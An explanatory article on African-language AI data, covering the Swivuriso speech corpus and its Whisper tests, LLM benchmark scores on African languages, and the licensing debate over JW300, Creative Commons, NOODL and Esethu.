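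Some of the speech is read aloud from sources such as a farming magazine, goat-keeping manuals and the government newspaper *Vuk'uzenzele*, which Marivate and other researchers had already turned into a text dataset. The rest is spontaneous. Language teams wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in each language. To get people to talk at length, they asked for reasons, for example what someone's favourite fruit was and why.

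The speakers are less varied in the smaller languages. In isiZulu each person contributed about an hour, but the 250 hours of Tshivenda came from 104 people, about 2.4 hours each. The isiNdebele figures show no recordings from people aged 40 or over. They also split exactly 50/50 between men and women and 60/40 between two age groups, so they may be recruitment targets rather than actual counts.

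The documentation is weakest on pay. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare promise "fair compensation", and Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues explain that rates varied by language, but neither gives an amount. That falls short of the reporting on pay that Marivate himself called for in 2026. The recordings are available under the open CC BY 4.0 licence, but the terms on the group's download page, dsfsi-anv's *Swivuriso*, also forbid using them to clone or synthesise voices.

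### What the recordings are good for

Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues tested the data on Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. They measured word error rate, which works much like HTER but for transcripts, so it can also exceed 100%. Before training on Swivuriso, Whisper had an error rate of 223% in Setswana because it produced long stretches of text that nobody had spoken. After training, the rate was 13%. In Xitsonga, it fell from 190% to 12%.

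They also compared Swivuriso with NCHLT, an older corpus of South Africans reading aloud. A model trained on NCHLT had an error rate of 14% on NCHLT's test and 71% on Swivuriso's. The model trained on Swivuriso had an error rate of 24% on Swivuriso's test and 29% on NCHLT's. They conclude that Swivuriso covers a broader range of speech. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. NCHLT clips average less than five seconds and Swivuriso clips about 22, so the NCHLT model was trained on much less audio and on no long recordings.

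In another test, of how much speech a language needs, the error rate in isiXhosa fell from about 40% with 50 hours of training data to 26% with 150 hours and 24% with 250. Error rates in isiZulu and Tshivenda barely changed after 150 hours, though the rate in Xitsonga kept falling. These results suggest that the Masakhane African Languages Hub's 500-hour target may be higher than some languages need, and that the money might do more good if spent on additional languages. However, the models were trained only briefly, and they might benefit more from the extra hours if they were trained for longer.

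Some of Swivuriso's reference texts are also faulty. In one example, the speaker translated part of an English prompt into isiZulu while reading it. The model transcribed the isiZulu correctly but was marked down for it. Even so, other work has begun to use the data. *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) used 50 hours per language to test a different kind of speech recogniser. The group has held back 5% of the recordings for future contests so that developers can't train on them.

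### Who wrote what

Marivate's page in the ACL Anthology lists MasakhaNER 2.0, MasakhaPOS, the WMT 2022 report and BRIGHTER. It doesn't list the first MasakhaNER or AfriSenti, and neither paper names Marivate as an author. The last column of the table gives other authors with a University of Pretoria affiliation in MasakhaNER 2.0 or Swivuriso. That affiliation doesn't prove they belonged to Data Science for Social Impact.

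| Work | First author | Marivate an author? | Others at Pretoria, then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasakhaNER (2021) | Adelani | No | None |
| MasakhaNER 2.0 (2022) | Adelani | Yes | Macucwa, Mokono, Abdulmumin (later) |
| WMT 2022 report | Adelani | Yes | None |
| AfriSenti (2023) | Muhammad | No | Abdulmumin (later) |
| MasakhaPOS (2023) | Dione | Yes | Macucwa, Sindane |
| FLORES corrections (2024) | Abdulmumin | Yes, last | Abdulmumin |
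| BRIGHTER (2025) | Muhammad | Yes | Abdulmumin |
| Swivuriso (2025) | Marivate and Olaleye, equally | Yes | 14 of the other 21 authors |

Idris Abdulmumin, one of AfriSenti's two leading authors, later worked at Pretoria, but was at Ahmadu Bello University in Nigeria when AfriSenti came out in February 2023. Abdulmumin was affiliated with Pretoria by December 2025 and had probably moved by 2024, since the FLORES paper lists Abdulmumin first and Marivate last. AfriSenti is therefore not the Pretoria group's work.

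Long author lists are also hard to interpret. MasakhaNER 2.0 has 45 authors, three of them then at Pretoria, and an author could have done anything from designing the study to coordinating one language. Pretoria's role is much clearer in Swivuriso, where 15 of the 22 authors worked at the university. In that paper, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues thank Masakhane for its support, but none of them lists it as an affiliation.

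### How well language models handle African languages

Much of this labelled data now serves to test large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. AfroBench, a benchmark from 2025, covers 64 languages and 15 tasks, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). A shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, has seven tasks in 14 African languages. Four Masakhane researchers, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compiled its results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest African average:

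| Task | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Identifying a text's topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Knowledge questions | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The model sorted short texts nearly as well in African languages as in English, but it fell more than 20 points behind in mathematics and translation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same averages. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, had a wider gap, averaging 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages. Azime and colleagues suspect that a shortage of training text is part of the cause. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large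 multilingual collection of web pages.

These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what the best systems could do by late 2026. The test also has flaws. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 on English reading comprehension while the much smaller Gemma 3 scored 93.4, which suggests that question wording or answer format affected some results. Three of the seven tasks also reuse FLORES sentences, so errors like those the native speakers corrected could affect more than the translation scores.

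A small model can compete with much more general systems if its developers concentrate on one language. In *Pula*, Brown and Marivate (2025) trained models for Setswana and English, and the two largest translated between these languages better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also released the largest collection of Setswana text to date. But they used language models to translate their two tests of knowledge and reasoning into Setswana, so native speakers need to check those tests, as FLORES also required.

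## Who owns African-language data: copyright, open licences and the new alternatives

Several people can have a claim to a recording of someone speaking Dholuo, a Kenyan language also called Luo. The speaker's voice is personal information, which privacy law may protect. The person or organisation that makes the recording normally holds the copyright in it. If the speaker reads from a newspaper or a radio script, a publisher or broadcaster may own the words. A funder may have made free release a condition of the grant. Other Dholuo speakers may feel that the language belongs to all of them, but copyright law gives that claim little weight.

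Copyright protects particular works, such as a recording or an article, and a language isn't a work. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* quotes Melissa Omino, who heads CIPIT, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law, which is part of Kenya's Strathmore University. She says that researchers who record a community create a copyrighted work, which belongs to whoever made the recording. Someone who selects and arranges material may also have rights in the resulting dataset.

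Contracts can change this default. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces a collection of African speech and explains that the company's African partners keep ownership of the data they gathered, although anyone can download it. The IPKat's *Participatory research and joint authorship/production of African datasets* (2024) discusses a "split sheet" on which contributors to a dataset record who did what and can agree on percentage shares before the work starts.

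Broadcasters hold some of the best archives of African speech, and they know the recordings may be valuable. Okorie and Marivate (2024) report in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that researchers who asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language data were told they would need a licence first, because models trained on the data could make money.

### The withdrawal of JW300

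Nobody settled these questions in advance for JW300, the text collection behind most of Masakhane's first translation models. Agić and Vulić, who describe the collection in *JW300*, copied its 109 million sentences from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, mainly from the magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. They described its licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", meaning roughly that people could reuse it for non-commercial purposes, but the text wasn't theirs to license.

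The website's terms prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission to use the material, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused. In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) writes that OPUS, the public library of translated texts that had hosted JW300, removed it after a legal audit. Masakhane had to stop using the collection and rely more on data its members made. Okorie and Marivate write that the withdrawal had a major impact on African-language research.

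The same work might have had a different legal status elsewhere. The European Union has copyright exceptions for text and data mining, and American courts can excuse some copying as fair use. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. Masakhane's volunteers were spread across many of these countries, so their legal risks differed.

JW300 was unusually large, but unclear rights are common in the field. In 2026 three pairs of students published audits of 249 African NLP projects, all under the title *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*. They used records from the Data Science Law Lab, a University of Pretoria research group separate from Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI). Gordon and Madekufamba (2026) rated 57% of the projects medium risk and 37% high risk. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) rated 58% medium risk but only 24% high risk.

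The high-risk figures differ because the scoring rules differ, so neither figure reliably estimates how many projects break the law. The scores mostly measure missing paperwork, such as an unstated licence or no stated legal basis for using a text. Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) sorted the projects into six groups and found that the typical licence status in five of them was "not stated" or ambiguous. These studies are student work, but each found that poor documentation is widespread.

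### The argument over openness

Dataset makers usually avoid such uncertainty by choosing a standard licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. Under CC0, the owner gives up their rights as far as the law allows. CC BY lets anyone use and change the data if they give credit. CC BY-SA also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence, a condition called "share-alike". CC BY-NC requires credit and rules out commercial use.

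Okorie and Marivate argue that these choices can leave the people who supplied the data with little control. Their main example is MakerereNLP, a Masakhane project that made text and speech datasets for languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya. Volunteers recorded some of the speech. The project chose CC BY-SA, so a company can build a product from the recordings and sell it to those volunteers. The licence may also discourage a company from improving the data, because it would have to share the adapted version with competitors.

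The other standard licences don't solve the problem. CC0 removes the company's difficulty but gives contributors even less, since they lose the right to credit. CC BY-NC lets the owner charge businesses, but the owner may be unable to tell whether a commercial model contains the data. Okorie and Marivate still support openness, which they credit with much of the growth of African NLP. They want licences that give contributors more say, and they think new contracts could achieve this sooner than new laws.

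Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, warn, like Birhane and colleagues, that large companies gain most from open data. They add that a small African firm may still be applying for grants when a larger rival launches its product, so identical licence terms produce unequal results. They compare this with a South African Constitutional Court ruling on access to books for people with visual disabilities, which held that fairness can require different treatment. The court was deciding what the state owes its citizens, so the ruling supports their reasoning but doesn't bind dataset owners.

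Okorie and Omino's evidence of harm is weaker than their argument. In one story, based on their years of conversations with African researchers, four researchers release a dataset under CC0 on their funder's instructions, and a technology company uses it to build a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story isn't a documented case, and the company's use wouldn't stop anyone else from using the data. Local firms would be harmed if the company reached customers first and left no market for them. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence about actual markets.

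The case for plain open licences is also strong. They let researchers and students use data without negotiating and combine several datasets without hiring a lawyer. Maastricht University Library's *Data Terms of Use* recommends CC0 to remove legal doubt, and notes that academic norms still call for citation. Open data also lets other people check results. The native speakers who corrected the FLORES test set could publish their version because they were free to alter and share the original.

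Funders like standard licences for similar reasons. *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* describes Creative Commons' efforts to get major research funders to agree on CC BY or CC0, but asks what is lost through that uniformity when communities have no other way to govern their data. At a July 2025 workshop covered in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, Marivate warned that funders who insist on openness can make projects harder to sustain.

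### What NOODL requires

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is meant to keep the convenience of a standard licence while requiring more of users in rich countries. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community. Chijioke Okorie, who leads the Data Science Law Lab, was the project's principal investigator, and Omino was co-investigator. CIPIT's *NOODL* credits the drafting to researchers at the Law Lab, CIPIT and DSFSI, along with members of the African dataset community. Esethu, a later alternative, cites the licence with six authors, listing Okorie first and Marivate last. Marivate and his group therefore helped to develop NOODL, but Okorie and Omino led the work. Mozilla and Meta helped to fund the Law Lab's research. The licence was launched in September 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba in Senegal.

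Section 1 of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License defines the ordinary recipient as a person or entity that is a citizen and resident of a developing country (CIPIT, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*). A developing country here means any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income (Tarkowski, 2026, *An experiment in equitable data licensing*). An earlier Creative Commons licence for developing nations used the same definition (licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB).

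Section 2 lets recipients in developing countries use, change and share the data without payment. Section 3 requires them to give credit and to release adapted data under NOODL or a compatible licence. They must also verify the recipient's location before sending data to a richer country.

Under section 3, users outside developing countries must also pay or provide some other benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider decides what it wants, which could be money, computing time or a share in the research. This flexibility suits different communities, but a company can't tell from the licence what it will have to provide.

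Section 4 disclaims any guarantee of quality. Under section 5, users who break the terms lose their rights but can regain them by correcting the violation within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to adjust.

The rule on commercial use is less clear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing nations, and may not sell what they make from it to people in their own community. The apparent aim is to keep people from paying for products made from their own speech. But the rule would also stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a Dholuo app in Kenya, which is the kind of business the licence is meant to help.

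Tarkowski's analysis of the legal text contradicts this. He finds no general restriction on commercial use and says users in developing countries get permissive terms similar to those of Creative Commons. CIPIT's section-by-section account repeats the restriction but cites an explanatory leaflet for it, not the licence. According to CIPIT's later project page, users in developing countries must keep the data within developing nations, but the page doesn't limit where they can sell products. The evidence better supports the reading that African users may sell products at home. Since two of the licence's creators have published the opposite view, a cautious start-up should still get the provider's agreement in writing.

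### Esethu and its isiXhosa dataset

The Esethu licence distinguishes Africa from the rest of the world, rather than developing countries from developed ones. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) present it as a way for a dataset to fund its own growth, and name NOODL and Māori data licences as inspirations. Most of them worked at Lelapa AI, and Marivate is listed under both that company and DSFSI.

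Esethu allows anyone to use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA, which combines the credit, non-commercial and share-alike conditions. Businesses must request a separate commercial licence. African businesses don't pay a fee, but they still have to ask, and under the licence text the owners "may" agree but don't have to.

A business counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country. One that operates elsewhere also qualifies if its largest shareholding is African. A foreign company's African subsidiary might qualify under the first test, depending on how the data's owners interpret "headquarters". A Nigerian-owned firm in London would qualify under the second, though it wouldn't count as a developing-country user under NOODL.

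The commercial agreement requires the parties to spend all proceeds on more isiXhosa data, or on another African language if they agree. Rajab and colleagues project that a 10-hour dataset could grow to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost of making the dataset and rises by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that would give:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

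At the original cost per hour, this would pay for fewer than two more hours of speech, so the projection must depend on further assumptions, such as many more customers or much cheaper recording. They also call the growth "approximately 50-fold", although 893 hours is about 89 times the starting size. The projection is not evidence that the model can sustain itself.

The dataset is small, with 395 transcribed recordings. Four men and four women used phones and laptops to record themselves reading isiXhosa articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, the government newspaper also used for Swivuriso. Rajab and colleagues say the speakers received a fair rate but do not give the amount.

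To test the data, they trained a speech recogniser from Meta on the recordings of four speakers and measured it on two others. Its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, or about 13% fewer errors. The test set contained only 40 minutes of speech, so another pair of speakers might have given a noticeably different result. The experiment shows that the recordings are useful for training, but it doesn't test whether anyone will pay for them.

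### One dataset under five licences

Suppose a community releases 50 hours of transcribed speech. A Kenyan start-up wants to sell an app trained on it, a South African university wants to publish a corrected version for research, and a US company wants to sell its own app.

| Licence | Kenyan start-up | South African university | US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Free, no conditions | Free, no conditions | Free, no conditions |
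| CC BY | Free, with credit | Free, with credit | Free, with credit |
| CC BY-SA | Free, with credit; any adapted data it publishes must be CC BY-SA | Must give credit and publish the corrected version under CC BY-SA | Same terms as the start-up |
| NOODL | Free, with credit and share-alike; its right to sell at home is probable but disputed | Must give credit, use NOODL or a compatible licence, and check the location of recipients in richer countries | Must first provide the benefit the community asks for, then follow the other terms |
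| Esethu | Must request a commercial licence, with no fee | Free for non-commercial research, with credit and under the same licence | Must request a commercial licence and pay a fee |

The share-alike entries apply to published data. It is unsettled whether a trained model also counts as an adaptation, and the answer could matter more to both companies than anything else in the table.

### Objections to the new licences

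Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Once a dataset can be downloaded, its owners may never learn that a company has trained a model on it. Okorie and Omino concede this and suggest that governments set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Okorie and Marivate had raised the same problem with CC BY-NC, and a more elaborate licence doesn't remove it. NOODL and Esethu are most likely to influence companies that want to behave well or fear bad publicity.

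Companies may also have a free substitute, and a community can bargain only if it has something they can't easily get elsewhere. Swivuriso already offers about 500 hours of isiXhosa speech under CC BY, so a business has little reason to pay for 10 hours under Esethu. Similarly, Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although volunteers have validated only 30 of them.

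New licences also make datasets harder to combine. Van Gassen examined more than twenty families of African-language datasets and noted that nobody can merge CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material into one published dataset. NOODL and Esethu would probably be incompatible in the same way, since each requires adapted data to carry that licence's terms. Okorie and Omino acknowledge the problem and call for tools that check licence compatibility.

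Ordinary licences can be confusing too. Digital Divide Data's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a Kenyan speech dataset, carries a CC BY label, which allows commercial use and redistribution. But the dataset is restricted to research and can't be redistributed without permission.

Geography is a crude measure of power. Tarkowski noted in April 2026 that NOODL's extra duties didn't apply to China, so a large Chinese AI company could use the data on the same terms as a student in Kisumu, while a small charity in Portugal would owe a benefit. Even if the World Bank reclassified China, Chinese companies would have five years to adjust. During NOODL's consultation, people at Lelapa AI argued for a line between Africa and the rest of the world, which Esethu later adopted. That rule covers Chinese companies, but it also charges businesses in poor countries outside Africa. A test based on a company's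 size or revenue would fit the argument about power better, though it would be harder to apply.

Some advocates of openness doubt that such licences are open, because common definitions of open data don't allow discrimination between users. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can be open if it permits some access and use. That is too broad, because many paid licences would qualify. Tarkowski gives a better answer, which is that Creative Commons also offers licences that restrict commercial use, and that NOODL belongs with them on a spectrum of openness. NOODL is more open than a private contract and less open than CC BY.

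### Adoption so far

The first community to use NOODL was a group of Dholuo speakers working with Maseno University in Kenya. Maseno University's *Common Voice* explains that CC0 may not appeal to communities that have been exploited in the past, because they would be giving data to foreign companies for nothing in return. Community representatives attended workshops on licensing and helped choose NOODL. The resulting dataset, *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025), contains 51 hours of speech from 59 people.

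The terms on DhoNam's page don't match its licence, NOODL. The page only "encourages" users from developed countries to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, whereas NOODL requires them to provide a benefit first. The page also forbids users from redistributing the dataset, which NOODL allows. These differences could leave a company unsure which terms apply.

Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) was already under NOODL when Tarkowski described DhoNam as the only dataset to use the licence. It contains more than 350 short clips from radio stations in northern Uganda. The clips are in English, with local languages planned, and the broadcasters still own the original audio. Amara Hub also limits the dataset to non-commercial use, a condition that NOODL doesn't generally impose. Neither dataset's page mentions a benefit received from a user in a rich country, so the central idea of the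 licence remains untested.

Other projects have taken a simpler route. NaijaVoices' *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* (2025) uses CC BY-NC-SA, a standard licence that researchers already know, and businesses can ask for a commercial waiver. This arrangement resembles Esethu's but gives African firms no special treatment.

### Marivate's several roles

Marivate co-wrote the 2024 article on openness and the Esethu paper, and contributed to NOODL. His roles at the Lacuna Fund and Lelapa AI have also connected him to this debate. As an African company, Lelapa AI would pay no fee to use Esethu data commercially, while its foreign competitors would have to pay one.

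That gives the company an interest in licences of this kind, but it doesn't show that the interest shaped Marivate's views. The biography in the 2024 article names Lelapa AI, and the Esethu paper lists both of his affiliations. Esethu's commercial agreement reserves the proceeds for new datasets rather than ordinary company profit. Swivuriso, the largest dataset his university group has led, is available to Lelapa AI's competitors under CC BY.

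Marivate is one of the few people with experience of making African-language data, funding it and selling products based on it. That experience is useful in writing a workable licence, but it also makes outside evaluation more valuable. Tarkowski's report on NOODL only partly provides this, since Mozilla commissioned it and had supported the licence's development.
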